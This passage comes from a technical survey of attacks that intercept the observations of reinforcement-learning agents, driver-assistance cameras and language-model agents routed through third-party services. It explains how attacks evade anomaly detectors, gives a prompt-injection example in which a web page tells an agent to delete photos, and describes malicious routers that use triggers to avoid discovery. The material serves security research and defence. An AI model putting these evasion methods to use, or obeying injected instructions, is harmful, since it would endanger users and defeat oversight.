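When an attacker injects false observations only occasionally, the sequence can become inconsistent at each switch between true and false observations. Suppose the corridor robot is in cell 2 and the interceptor reports cell 4. The robot moves left and expects to be in cell 3. If the interceptor then stops attacking, the robot observes its true position, cell 1, and the mismatch exposes the attack.

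Ten isolated injections can leave 20 such breaks, one where each injection begins and one where it ends. A block of 100 false observations that follow from one another leaves two, and a false episode that starts with the first observation leaves none. If a detector notices each break independently with a probability of 0.1, it misses all 20 breaks only 12% of the time, but misses both ends of the long block 81% of the time. The ten injections are therefore much more likely to be detected, even though they alter far fewer observations.

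A detector can miss some breaks. A change of one brightness level may be smaller than the detector's ordinary prediction errors, and in a highly random environment a sudden jump can look like bad luck. An attacker could also wait until the false state is close to the true one before switching back. Stealth therefore depends on how far each observation lies from what the agent had reason to expect, and the number of injections is a poor measure of it, whether that number is high or low.

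Detectors based on this idea are as old as timed attacks. *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight* (2017) describes a program that predicts the current frame from earlier frames and actions. It runs the policy on both the predicted and delivered frames, and treats a large difference between the resulting action probabilities as a sign of attack. The agent can then act on the predicted frame instead.

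Tekgul and colleagues tested this defence in Pong against three attacks, each limited to changing each pixel by at most 0.01. Against the fast gradient sign method, which computes a new pattern for each frame, the agent kept its perfect score of 21. It scored 0.4 against UAP-O, which adds the same pattern to every frame, and −19.7 against the averaged-gradient attack. This is probably because a constant pattern is already present in the earlier frames, so the predicted frame contains it too and differs little from the observed one.

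Agents with a world model already predict their next observation, so they could compare it with the one they receive using little extra computation. But an attacker can also exploit their memory. *CIVA* (2026) attacks image-based agents of this type and focuses on how changes accumulate in the agent's internal estimate over time.

Some tests assess a whole episode at once. In a power-system setting, *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) compares all the false observations from an episode with the original ones, using a statistical distance called maximum mean discrepancy. If the distance is outside the normal range, the method reduces the attacker's permitted change until the observations look plausible. Some false readings break the usual patterns so badly that a simple plot would reveal them. However, this kind of comparison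 ignores the order of the readings, so ordinary readings in an impossible order could still pass.

### Watching the agent's actions

Tekgul and colleagues also built a detector that ignores the observations altogether. The Action Distribution Divergence Detector, or AD3, checks whether the agent's actions follow one another in their usual proportions. With the settings for Pong, it works like this:

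1. The agent plays 12 games in a safe environment. AD3 records the actions and estimates how likely each action is to follow each other action.
2. The agent plays 24 more safe games. AD3 keeps a running estimate of the same probabilities for each game and measures its KL divergence from the first estimate. The highest divergence in these games becomes the threshold.
3. In use, AD3 ignores the first 400 steps of a game, because an estimate from a few actions is unreliable.
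4. After that it raises an alarm if the divergence stays above the threshold for 90% of a 200-step window.

In Pong, AD3 caught every attacked game without a false alarm, across all 15 combinations of three kinds of agent and five attacks. In Freeway, it did the same for 12 of the 15 combinations. In the other three, it missed 20% to 50% of the attacked games, because some attacks changed only 20% to 30% of the agent's actions. Breakout was harder because an attacked game could end after 112 steps. For most combinations there, 70% to 100% of the alarms were correct, but for one, only 20% were.

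Tekgul and colleagues suggest suspending the game when the alarm goes off. Their agent never lost a game of Pong under that rule at a bound of 0.02, whereas an agent trained with Zhang and colleagues' robust method lost at least nine games out of ten. But the first alarm can't come before about step 580, which is almost 40 seconds into the game at 15 decisions per second, and a car would need an alarm much sooner.

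AD3 is designed for attacks that continue through the whole episode. Tekgul and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could evade it by injecting less often, though the attack would then do less damage. In Pong the reduction may be small, because the best-timed attacks in the 2020 tests by Sun and colleagues needed only about two forced actions per point, a few percent of the total. AD3 had trouble in Freeway even when attacks changed ten times that share of actions.

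Rare injections hardly affect a running average like AD3's, but each one risks a break in the sequence of observations that a prediction-based detector can detect. Continuous simulation avoids these breaks, but any error in the simulation recurs throughout the episode and shows up in the averages. Only a perfect illusory attack escapes both kinds of detector. It escapes AD3 because the agent's actions are part of the trajectory and keep their normal statistics.

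### Comparing the value expected with the value observed

Perfect simulation requires perfect knowledge, and a real attacker has to learn the system from somewhere. Rishi Rani and Massimo Franceschetti take up this case in *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They ask when an agent can notice that the attacker's model is slightly wrong. Their attacker first listens, then cuts the agent off from the real system, sends it simulated states and steers the system itself. The agent has no model of its environment, only the Q-values it learned in training. Its test runs as follows:

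1. After each step, the agent calculates how much the outcome fell short of what it expected:

   d = Q̂(o, a) − r − γ · V̂(o′),

   where o is the delivered observation, a the action, r the reward, o′ the next delivered observation, and V̂(o′) the highest Q-value in o′.
2. It keeps a separate average of d for each pair of state and action.
3. It sets aside the pairs that have come up too rarely for a reliable average.
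4. It raises an alarm if the largest remaining average, ignoring its sign, is above (1 + γ) · e, where e is a bound on the error in its Q-values.

With true observations, good and bad luck cancel out over time, and only the agent's own errors remain. Q̂ can be wrong by up to e and γ · V̂ by up to γ · e, which gives the threshold. If the observations come from the attacker's model, the average also shifts by the model's value error, which is the difference between what the next step is really worth on average and what it is worth in the simulation. Let Φ be the smallest value error over all pairs. Under attack, every average is then at least Φ − (1 + γ) · e in size. The test can guarantee detection without false alarms, given enough time, if this is above the threshold, that is, if

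Φ > 2(1 + γ) · e.

For example, a state-action pair might lead to a next state worth either 10 or 0, including the reward on the way. The true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, so the next step is worth 9 on average. The attacker has learned probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, so it simulates an average of 7, a value error of 2. With γ = 0.9, the condition becomes 2 > 3.8 · e, so e, the agent's error bound, must be below about 0.53.

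If e is 0.2, the alarm threshold is 0.38, and the average under attack settles between 1.62 and 2.38. If e is 0.6, the threshold is 1.14, but the average under attack could settle as low as 0.86 and never set off the alarm.

The averages are also unreliable after only a few visits. Since each simulated outcome is worth 10 or 0, chance alone typically shifts an average over four visits by about 2.3, which is more than the error the agent is looking for. After 100 visits, the typical shift falls to about 0.46. The guarantee applies only as the number of visits grows without limit, so it may not protect against an attacker who can wreck a machine in a minute.

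Rani and Franceschetti also prove a result for attackers who switch on and off. If the attacker is active for a fraction ν of the time, the shift shrinks in proportion and the condition becomes ν · Φ > 2(1 + γ) · e. In the example, an attacker who is active a quarter of the time causes a shift of only 0.5. The agent's error bound then has to be below about 0.13, and the agent needs about ten times as many visits to tell the shift from chance. Fewer false observations therefore provide less evidence for this test. But the proof assumes that every transition follows either the real probabilities or the attacker's model, and a jump that occurs when the attacker switches on or off follows neither. An agent that also checked for unlikely jumps would have evidence that the formula leaves out.

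The test also misses some errors because it measures only value. If the attacker's model confuses two next states of equal value, the value error is zero and the test can't detect the mistake, even if the states are at opposite ends of a building. The condition may also be stricter than necessary in practice. It uses the attacker's smallest error because the agent might visit only the pair that the attacker has modelled best, but one badly modelled pair is enough to set off the alarm.

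Under this condition, detection depends on how well the agent has learned the system compared with the attacker. The attacker's value error shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of its listening time, and the agent's error shrinks as the inverse square root of its training time. To stay ahead, the agent therefore needs training time proportional to the attacker's listening time, multiplied by a factor that grows as (1 + γ)²/(1 − γ)³. Rani and Franceschetti prove that no detector can improve on the proportionality to listening time.

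They checked this in a simulated random walk with 11 positions, where the reward was highest in the middle and the agent's moves often missed by one or two positions. When the agent had trained for 5,000 steps and the attacker had listened for 1,000, the test detected the attack and raised no false alarm when there was none. They then ran 1,000 trials for each combination of training and listening times. A straight line separated the combinations where detection mostly succeeded from those where it mostly failed, as the theory predicts.

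These simulations used γ = 0.4, so the agent gives little weight to rewards more than a few steps ahead. Under the formula, raising γ to 0.9 multiplies the training needed by about 400. The test also keeps a separate average for each state and action, which is impossible for an agent that works from images. It has not yet been extended to neural networks.

### What the interceptor cannot forge

All these detectors rely on information that passes through the interceptor, or on actions the agent takes in response to it. This includes rewards if the agent calculates them from its observations, as Franzmeyer and colleagues assume. To catch an attacker with a good simulator, the agent needs information from outside the channel, so Franzmeyer and colleagues call for defences in the hardware and the wider system.

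A second sensor can help the agent detect false observations, but only if it measures something that differs between the real and the simulated situation. When the corridor robot starts in cell 2, a consistent attacker reports cell 4. The robot moves left, and the attacker reports cell 3, where the robot stops and waits to charge. A wheel counter would not expose the attack, because the robot did move one cell to the left. A battery meter would show that no current was flowing. To hide this, the attacker would also have to falsify the meter, which may mean breaking into another part of the robot.

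A secret can also reveal false observations if it enters the system where the attacker can't read it, which means on the sensor's side. The random watermark that control engineers add to commands is not enough against an attacker who runs a simulation, because that attacker has to read the commands anyway. A sensor could sign each numbered observation with a secret key, which would stop an attacker on the cable but not one who had taken over the sensor. Another option is to vary a camera's settings at random and check that the pictures change accordingly.

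The third way an agent might detect false observations is by knowing the system better than the attacker does. Most deployed agents stop learning, while an attacker can go on listening for months, so an advantage from training will shrink. It lasts longest for actions that the agent tried in private and has not used since. For the corridor robot, moving left from cell 2 is such an action, and an attacker who only counts transitions would consider all five cells equally likely to come next. If the robot tests this move three times, which takes a few detours, the attacker's model has a 1 in 125 chance of getting all three results right. An attacker who had worked out that moving left has the same effect in every cell would pass the test.

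## Interception in real vehicles, 2022 onwards

To intercept what a car observes, an attacker first has to break into a computer or a network, and then deal with a driver, an emergency brake and other sensors. Since 2022, several groups have tested interception on driver-assistance software, car cameras and roadside video. They worked on their own equipment or on recordings, so they assumed the break-in had succeeded and tested what an attacker could then do with the channel.

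### Three routes to the camera frames

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, attacked OpenPilot, open-source driver-assistance software from Comma.ai. OpenPilot runs on a device that owners add to their cars, supports more than 250 car models and has over 10,000 active users. It steers and controls speed, but the driver has to supervise it at all times.

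OpenPilot's adaptive cruise control keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. A neural network estimates that car's distance and relative speed from 20 camera frames a second, and the software accelerates or brakes based on these estimates. If an interceptor makes the car ahead look farther away, OpenPilot speeds up.

Zhou and colleagues describe three routes to the frames.

| Route | Reads | Writes | Where the computation runs | Reach |
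|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware in the driver-assistance system | The system's software and the vehicle's network | Both | Inside the system | Every car with the same software and update mechanism |
| A wireless device on the vehicle's network | Network traffic | Network traffic | On the device or a remote server | One car |
| A screen or projection on the back of the car ahead | Network traffic | Nothing inside the car | On a remote server | One car |

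Malware could arrive through a compromised software update or a single remote login, after which the attacker needs no further connection to the car. The wireless device could be the attacker's own or a product that the owner has already installed. An attacker who uses a screen or projector is not an interceptor, because they change the scene and not the channel.

The experiments used the malware route. The attacker also needs detailed knowledge of the system, which OpenPilot's public source code provides. For a closed system, the attacker might buy or rent a car with the same software and take it apart.

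### Choosing the moment from a hazard analysis

The injection rule comes from hazard analysis, a method in safety engineering. The analyst lists combinations of a situation and a control action, and marks the ones that could lead to an accident. For acceleration, Zhou and colleagues marked one situation as dangerous, which has two conditions:

- The headway time, which is the distance to the car ahead divided by the follower's own speed, is no more than a safe limit of 2 to 3 seconds.
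- The follower is moving faster than the car ahead.

Suppose a car is travelling at 60 miles per hour, or about 27 metres per second, 50 metres behind a car travelling at 35. The headway time is 1.9 seconds and the gap is closing, so the interceptor injects false frames. If the car ahead were travelling at 65, the gap would be growing and the interceptor would let the true frames pass.

Unlike the rules for Atari agents, this one depends only on the physical danger. An attacker can write it from general knowledge of cruise control, without training data, and apply it to other cars with the same function. The rule includes no comparison between the present moment and later ones, but this hardly matters because the attack has no limit on the number of steps and one collision is enough.

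### Keeping the false frame up to date

The car ahead moves and changes size in the picture, so a pattern computed for one frame may not fit the next. The malware therefore updates its pattern with every frame:

1. An object detector finds the car ahead and draws a box around it.
2. A second calculation picks out the pixels in the box that most affect the estimated distance.
3. The program adjusts those pixels to make the estimated distance grow, with a penalty for large changes.
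4. When the box moves or grows in the next frame, the program moves the pattern with it, fills any new area with zeros, and continues from the values it already has.

In the third step, the program targets the trend in the distance instead of the distance itself, because a sudden jump might set off an anomaly detector. It also keeps the pixel changes within the noise range assumed by the filter that combines camera and radar readings, so the filter doesn't correct them.

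The fourth step saves time, which matters because the next frame arrives after 50 milliseconds, too soon to work out a good pattern from scratch. Finding the car ahead took about 10 milliseconds on an actual OpenPilot device, so the total overhead of 1.5 milliseconds that Zhou and colleagues report presumably excludes that step.

### Collisions with and without safeguards

The main tests ran the OpenPilot software in a driving simulator. A car doing 60 miles per hour started 75 metres behind a slower one, which behaved differently in each of four scenarios. The table gives the share of 1,000 simulations that ended in a collision. "Driver and checks" means a simulated driver plus OpenPilot's limits on its own commands.

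| False frames | Timing | No safeguards | Driver and checks, with emergency braking off or using the altered frames | Driver and checks, with emergency braking on its own camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted pattern | Hazard rule | 100% | 82.6% | 48.7% |
| Standard gradient attack | Hazard rule | 53.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random noise | Hazard rule | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Adapted pattern | Random | 3.5% | not tested | not tested |

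With the same kind of pattern, attacks timed by the hazard rule caused 28.6 times as many collisions as randomly timed attacks. But the hazard rule also set how long each attack lasted, while the random attacks lasted only 0.5 to 2.5 seconds each, so the ratio reflects the combined effect of timing and duration.

The paper's abstract gives the attack an "82.6% higher evasion rate than baselines". According to the full text, the attack caused a collision 82.6% of the time despite the driver and the command checks. The other attacks caused none under these conditions, so the difference is 82.6 percentage points. The figure applies only if emergency braking is off or relies on the altered frames. When the emergency brake had its own camera, it came on in every simulation, but too late in 48.7% of them.

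The simulated driver notices any anomaly within a hundredth of a second and reacts 2.5 seconds later. Anomalies include warnings, unexpected acceleration, a very short gap and visible tampering on OpenPilot's screen. By default, the driver notices tampering when the average change to the pixels exceeds 15%. The attack's success rate fell to 20.4% with a threshold of 1% and to zero with a threshold of 0.5%. These thresholds are hard to apply to real people because the simulation takes the size of the change directly from the attacker's pattern, while a real driver has no unaltered frame to compare with the one on the screen.

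A user study gives better evidence on this point. Thirty people sat in a parked car, watched recorded drives on OpenPilot's screen and said whether they would take over. Nobody said the video would make them take over when the pattern was at the strength used in the main tests, but more than three quarters said it would when the video showed random noise.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the attack on a real car, a 2020 Lexus. While the car was driving, they gave the true frames to the network that controlled it and the altered frames to a copy of that network. The copy overestimated the distance to the car ahead by 15.3 metres on average. At a closing speed of 25 miles per hour, that error corresponds to about 1.4 seconds less warning.

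For a complete test, they built a dummy car from plastic pipe, put a picture of a car's rear on the back and moved it with two remote-controlled robots. The Lexus followed the dummy at about 5 miles per hour when it received true frames, but drove into the dummy when the frames were altered, even though emergency braking was on. The warning came 1.5 to 2.2 seconds before the impact, which is less time than the average driver needs to react.

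In the simulator, adding radar reduced the error in the estimated distance but did not prevent the collisions. Filtering the frames by compressing them, smoothing them, adding noise or reducing the number of colours either left the attack working or made the cruise control unsafe when the frames had not been altered.

### Falsifying the frames or the commands

Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System*, had earlier attacked OpenPilot by altering the commands it sent to the accelerator, brakes and steering. Their attacker read the car's speed, its position in the lane and the distance to the car ahead, but did not change these readings. It used a hazard table to decide when to attack. For example, it steered left when the car was already within 10 centimetres of the left edge of its lane.

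These attacks caused a hazard in 83.4% of 1,440 simulations, and 99.7% of the hazards came without a warning from the system. The 83.4% is not comparable with the 82.6% from 2025, because hazards also included unsafe gaps, needless stops and lane departures. Only 44.5% of the simulations ended in an accident. The simulations included a driver but not emergency braking.

Random timing worked much better in this study, causing hazards in 39.8% of simulations. With commands of fixed strength, using the hazard table raised this to 76.6%, about twice as many. Random timing probably did well partly because steering attacks forced the car out of its lane in about a second and a half, so even a short attack at a random moment had a fair chance of succeeding. The 28.6-fold advantage in 2025 came from rear-end collisions, which take longer to cause.

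In 2025, Zhou and colleagues compared altering the camera frames with altering the commands. With emergency braking off, altering the commands caused collisions in 81.9% of simulations, almost the same share as altering the frames. When emergency braking was on and used the same camera as the cruise control, altered commands caused collisions in 20.3% of simulations, while altered frames still caused them in 82.6%. If only the commands are altered, the emergency brake still receives true frames and reacts to the car ahead, whereas false frames mislead both the brake and the cruise control.

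A further test supports this explanation. The researchers recorded the commands that OpenPilot issued when false frames deceived it, then forced the same commands on a car that received true frames. This caused collisions in only 34.5% of simulations.

According to *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), altered camera input shows up as visibly corrupted frames in the logs, while altered output shows up as a steady bias in the steering. However, the input attacks used noise, blur or entirely synthetic frames, and a pattern that people overlook on a screen would be harder to find in a log.

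### False stop signs on a car's internal network

Peri and Wool (2024), in *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, considered a different attacker on the network route, a thief who wants the car to stop safely in order to steal it or its cargo. Sending commands to the brakes would require access to the car's control network, which modern cars protect fairly well. The thief instead breaks into a more exposed computer on the internal network that carries the video, gets between the camera and the driver-assistance computer, and adds a stop sign or a red light to the picture so that the car brakes on its own.

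The tests used a Kia Niro fitted with a research camera and a computer instead of a commercial driver-assistance system. A standard object detector showed whether the computer would have recognized the false sign, but the car did not actually brake.

The attacker can replace a whole frame, a horizontal stripe or a small patch. To make a patch, the attacker copies a strip of the previous frame, adds the sign and inserts the strip into the current frame. Peri and Wool assume the attacker has no time to hold back the current frame and rework it, which makes their attacker weaker than the standard interceptor.

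The first defences to be tried monitored only the video stream. Some checked frame numbers and timestamps, and others looked for sudden changes in colour or movement between frames. A crude attack that repeated one image set off most of them, but a patch changed too little of the frame to do so. On a large public collection of driving videos, the colour and movement checks did no better than chance at telling whether a frame contained a patch.

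Peri and Wool also argue that extra sensors would not stop this attack. Driver-assistance systems tend to act on a confident detection from a single sensor, because ignoring a real stop sign is more dangerous than stopping for a false one. An attacker can therefore add a false object by fooling one sensor, whereas hiding a real object requires fooling every sensor that could detect it.

### Changing the width of every frame

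Their answer resembles the watermark from industrial control. The defender asks the camera to change the width of each frame at random and checks that the frames comply. With *b* random bits per frame, the possible widths are

W = 1,936 − 2k pixels, where k is a whole number from 0 to 2^b − 1.

Three bits give eight widths, from 1,936 down to 1,922 pixels. People hardly notice the difference.

If the attacker replaces a whole frame and gets the width wrong, the defender raises an alarm. The camera sometimes applied a request one frame late, so the check accepts either of the last two widths. With eight possible widths, the check should catch a single false frame with probability (7/8)², or 77%. In the tests, it caught 69% to 75%.

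A stripe or patch does not change the declared width of the frame, so it sets off no alarm. But the camera sends its pixels row by row, and if the false rows are too long or too short, each one starts a little further out of place. The false stop sign needed a strip of 135 rows, so an error of four pixels per row adds up to 540 pixels and smears the sign diagonally across the picture. The colours change too, because each sensor pixel records only one colour. The detector then usually fails to recognize the sign.

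The best attack against three random bits lasted 0.2 seconds, with a probability of 0.19%, but stopping a car takes at least 2.58 seconds of continuous detection. The test camera recorded only five frames per second, so Peri and Wool scaled the duration to 20 frames per second, at which 0.2 seconds is four false frames in a row. At that rate, stopping the car takes 52 false frames in a row. If a patch fits each frame with a probability of 1/8, independently of the others, the chance of 52 successes in a row is about 1 in 10⁴⁷.

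The 0.2-second attack replaced whole frames, so it counted as successful if it did not set off the alarm. The false sign in these frames is perfectly recognizable even when the alarm goes off, so the car also needs a safe response to the alarm, such as ignoring the camera and alerting the driver.

An attacker who can read the width requests can defeat the defence by preparing a false image for each width. Peri and Wool acknowledge this, and note that cryptographic authentication of the link between camera and computer would give fuller protection but add complexity. Neither measure would stop the malware in the OpenPilot tests, which altered frames after they had reached the device, because those frames would have the right width and a valid signature.

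### Erasing pedestrians at an intersection

Some intersections have fixed cameras connected to a roadside computer, which detects pedestrians and broadcasts warnings to approaching vehicles. An interceptor on such a camera could affect every vehicle that relies on the warnings. Hasan, Salek and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems*, tested this kind of attack with video from an intersection in South Carolina. They assumed the attacker has access to the roadside computer or to the video stream before it reaches the detector.

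The attacker's program runs a pedestrian detector on each frame. For every person it finds, it takes the most recent frame in which that part of the picture was empty, copies the empty patch over the person and blends the edges. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the victim's neural network, but the camera must stay still, because in a moving car the old background would no longer fit.

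The table gives the results for two detectors. A frame counts as a success if the detector no longer finds any pedestrian in it.

| Detector | Frame size | Fewer detections | Successful frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26 | 1280 × 720 | 97.59% | 94.48% |
| YOLO26 | 1920 × 1080 | 91.21% | 88.96% |
| Faster R-CNN | both sizes | about 87% | 71–75% |

Three existing programs for detecting manipulated images did little better than guessing on these frames.

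The attack took 0.074 to 0.172 seconds per frame, compared with a limit of 0.1 seconds for safety messages between vehicles. It stayed under the limit only with the faster detector, and even then left little time for the system's own work. The measurements come from a powerful data-centre graphics card, and an attacker using an ordinary roadside computer would probably need much longer.

The test used 191 daytime frames taken two seconds apart, so it does not show how the attack would look in continuous video. Hasan and colleagues also left out frames for which they had no empty background to copy. A success rate of 94.48% leaves pedestrians visible in about one frame in 18. If those frames were spread evenly through a video with ten frames per second, the detector would find someone about every two seconds, which might be enough to trigger a warning.

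### Whether anyone could hold this position

Researchers disagree about whether attackers like these are realistic. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) argues that an attacker usually can't edit another agent's observations and has to act in the world they share. Other drivers can influence what a car's camera records, but they can't add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) states, "Such low-level access is rarely possible."

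Gleave and colleagues showed that an attacker may not need to control the channel that carries the agent's observations. In one of their simulated games, a humanoid robot has to run past a blocker. They trained a blocker that lay on the ground in contorted positions and never stood up or touched the runner. It won 86% of the games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. When they replaced the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a fixed value, the runner won 99% of the games. This shows that the blocker had won by influencing what the runner observed, even though every observation was accurate.

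Of the ways to attack OpenPilot, only the screen or projection on the car ahead fits this view, and it is easy to notice. In the user study, 80% of the participants said they would take over if they saw a printed pattern from an earlier physical attack. Hasan and colleagues made people disappear from camera footage, but they assumed the attacker had access to the video, which other road users don't have.

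*Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022) cites cases in which attackers installed their own firmware on Hyundai and Tesla cars. These cases are evidence that an intruder can gain deep access to a production car, but they don't show how often this happens. None of the vehicle studies measures that either, so they don't refute Gleave's "rarely".

Khazraei and colleagues object to a different assumption. An attacker who has taken over the sensors, they argue, would not stop at small changes, because stealthy attacks on control systems work by letting the false data grow. Suppose a system drifts from its target by a factor of 1.1 at each step unless the controller corrects it:

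x(t+1) = 1.1 · x(t) + u(t),

where x is the true distance from the target and u is the correction. The interceptor reports x − s instead of x, starts with s = 0.001 and lets s grow by the same factor of 1.1. The reported value then follows exactly the equation that the controller expects, and the controller keeps it near zero. The true x therefore follows s, which passes 1 after 73 steps. A perturbation bound of 0.05 would have stopped this growth after 41 steps.

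An attacker who intercepts a camera feed has to supply images that show the false position, such as a road shifted to one side. Khazraei and colleagues simulated such attacks on a pendulum and on a car in its lane. They proved that for some systems no detector could do much better than guessing. Systems are most at risk if they diverge quickly without control and their controller normally steadies them quickly. The proofs assume that the attacker knows the system's dynamics and can also falsify other sensors' readings where necessary.

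The usual argument for small changes is that they help the attacker get past safety checks. Tekgul and colleagues limited their attacker to small changes for this reason, and ruled out swapping frames or adding random noise as too easy to detect. In 2025, Zhou and colleagues tested this argument by replaying seven seconds of recorded video to OpenPilot. When they started the recording at the best-matching moment, the car crashed in 95.1% of simulations without safeguards. A simulated driver with a reaction time of 2.5 seconds prevented every crash by taking control. But the test counted that time from the first false frame, so it assumed that the driver would notice the switch at once.

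The other vehicle studies support the reply less. A false stop sign or an erased pedestrian completely changes its part of the picture, yet both passed checks designed to detect manipulated video. As with the detectors for simulated agents, a large change can go unnoticed if it fits the rest of the scene.

The two sides also measure the size of an alteration differently. The pattern used against OpenPilot changed no pixel by more than 1.5% of the brightness scale, so it was small by Tekgul and colleagues' measure. Khazraei and colleagues measure the change in the state that the controller infers from the picture, and the same pattern shifted the inferred position of the car ahead by about 15 metres.

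## Interception of language-model agents' traffic, 2025 onwards

A language-model agent consists of a language model, which reads and writes text, and software that carries out the actions specified in that text, such as searching files, running commands or sending email. Many users send all of their agent's traffic through a service that someone else runs. An attacker who runs such a service can read the traffic without breaking into the user's computer, whereas an attacker who wants a car's camera frames has to break into the car first.

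### The loop and three places to attack it

Each function that the software offers the model is a tool. The agent works in a loop, which Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, describe roughly as follows:

1. The software sends the model the user's request, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model replies with text and often a tool call, which names a tool and gives its inputs.
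3. The software runs the tool.
4. The tool returns a result, which the software includes in its next request to the model.

The model is the victim policy, the tool call is its action, and the tool's result is part of its next observation. *From Assistant to Double Agent* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on the personal assistant OpenClaw, also includes the user's messages, outside content and stored memories in the observation.

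Suppose a user asks an agent to delete old photos from a laptop once their backup has finished. The backup tool reports "incomplete", so the agent should wait. An attacker in any of three positions could still get the photos deleted.

- An attacker between the tool and the software changes the result to "complete". The model then orders the deletion, which would be correct if the result were true.
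- An attacker between the software and the model can make the same change while the result is on its way to the model. This attacker can also leave the result alone and change the model's reply from "check again later" to "delete the photos".
- An attacker who controls a single web page writes an instruction on it to delete the photos, and hopes that the agent reads the page and obeys.

Only the attackers in the first two positions are interceptors. The attacker with the web page uses indirect prompt injection, which changes the environment but not the channel, so the agent receives the page's instruction exactly as written. This attacker can't read the agent's traffic or choose which step to attack, and succeeds only if the model follows the instruction.

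A defence against prompt injection may not cover attacks that alter an agent's traffic. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) learns which sequences of tool calls are normal for an agent and blocks the rest. It stopped 94.3% of otherwise successful prompt injections in two benchmarks and let about 95% of legitimate runs proceed. But Sequeira and colleagues assume that everything the agent retrieves arrives unaltered, and they explicitly exclude man-in-the-middle attacks.

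An interceptor who changes the model's reply is, strictly speaking, attacking the agent's actions. The rest of this literature concerns attacks on observations, which here means changing a tool result on its way to the model. Most of the evidence about real intermediaries concerns altered replies, while the evidence about false tool results comes from benchmarks.

### Why routers hold the position by design

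A router is a service that accepts requests for many language models and forwards each request to a provider. Users choose routers to reach all the models through one account, to pay less, or to get access from regions that a provider doesn't serve. They start using a router by entering its address in the agent's settings.

When an agent reaches a model provider through a router, one encrypted connection runs from the agent's software to the router and another from the router to the provider. The router has to read a request to know where to send it, so it decrypts everything that passes through. Its operator can read the traffic without breaking the encryption, which an attacker elsewhere on the network would have to do. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) point out that no provider uses cryptography to protect the traffic between the client and the model from changes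 along the way. The software therefore can't tell whether a tool call came from the model or from the router.

Many agents let users send their traffic through a router. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked at 25 interactive agents and similar programs among the most-used applications on OpenRouter, a large router service, and found that 23 let users supply their own credentials or choose where the traffic goes.

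Routers can also form chains. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026), a summary of the full study by Liu and colleagues, gives an example: a reseller buys from a wholesaler, the wholesaler buys from OpenRouter, and OpenRouter forwards the request to the company running the model. Every company in the chain can read and change the traffic, but the user chose only the first.

A router can change observations from earlier steps, because agent software usually sends the conversation so far with every request. The router would have to repeat the change each time, because the software's own copy of the conversation still contains the true result. An interceptor on a camera cable, by contrast, can't alter frames that an Atari agent already holds in memory.

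Users can run a router themselves, which removes the unknown operator but still leaves a program that can read and change everything. In March 2026, attackers released malicious versions of LiteLLM, a widely used router program, that stole credentials, as Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) recount in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*

### A test of 428 routers

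In April 2026, Liu and colleagues published a test of 28 paid routers bought from online shops and 400 free ones from public communities. They opened an account on each, ran a coding agent through it in an isolated environment, and executed every tool call that came back. The agent's traffic included planted credentials whose later use they could trace.

| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
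|---|---|---|
| Put malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Used a trigger to decide when to do so | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet | 0 | 1 |

According to Crosley, a router counted as injecting code only if it had changed a tool call into a command or software package under an attacker's control. Nine routers did so, or 2.1% of the sample. That share doesn't apply to routers in general, because most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the study left out corporate and invitation-only services.

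An honest operator can also unknowingly pass traffic to an attacker. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured routers as decoys, and other people's services began sending traffic through them. The decoys received 99 credentials and 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of these sessions, the agent was running commands without asking for approval.

### Triggers as injection rules

Crosley reports that one of the two routers with triggers passed the first 50 requests through unchanged before it started to inject. The other injected only if the session appeared to run without human approval and the project used the Rust or Go programming language.

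These two triggers look designed to avoid discovery, whereas the rules for attacking Atari agents were based on estimates of how much harm an injection would do at a given step. Anyone who tested the first router with 50 requests or fewer would have found nothing wrong, and the second router injected its command when nobody would see it before it ran. Avoiding discovery makes sense for an attacker who may need only one command to take over a computer. An interceptor with a step budget gives up one later opportunity with each injection, but a router operator who is discovered may lose all later opportunities and every customer.

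The sample may contain more than nine malicious routers. A router triggered only by a particular tool, keyword or time of day would have passed the test if that trigger never occurred.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues tested 20 routers that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 in *What the Middleman Delivers* (November 2026). They screened 3,332 replies for malicious code and confirmed none. This does not contradict the earlier study, because if 2.1% of routers injected code, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about 65% of the time. Their sample also excluded services without an English interface or card payment, and they sent separate, harmless requests, which might not trigger an attack that waits for a long session or a credential.

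Wu and colleagues also found that four routers returned tool calls although the request had disabled them, and that five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. (Tokens are the pieces of text by which providers measure and bill usage.) These five routers may have added text to what the model read, which would change its observation, or they may have overstated the token count on the bill. The researchers could not tell which.

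### What happens after a router changes a reply

Fu and colleagues tested whether agents would carry out injected tool calls. They recorded normal runs of three programming tasks, then replayed the model's replies, changing one reply at a random turn in each run. They tested each configuration with 400 malicious tool calls on each of the three tasks, for a total of 1,200 runs.

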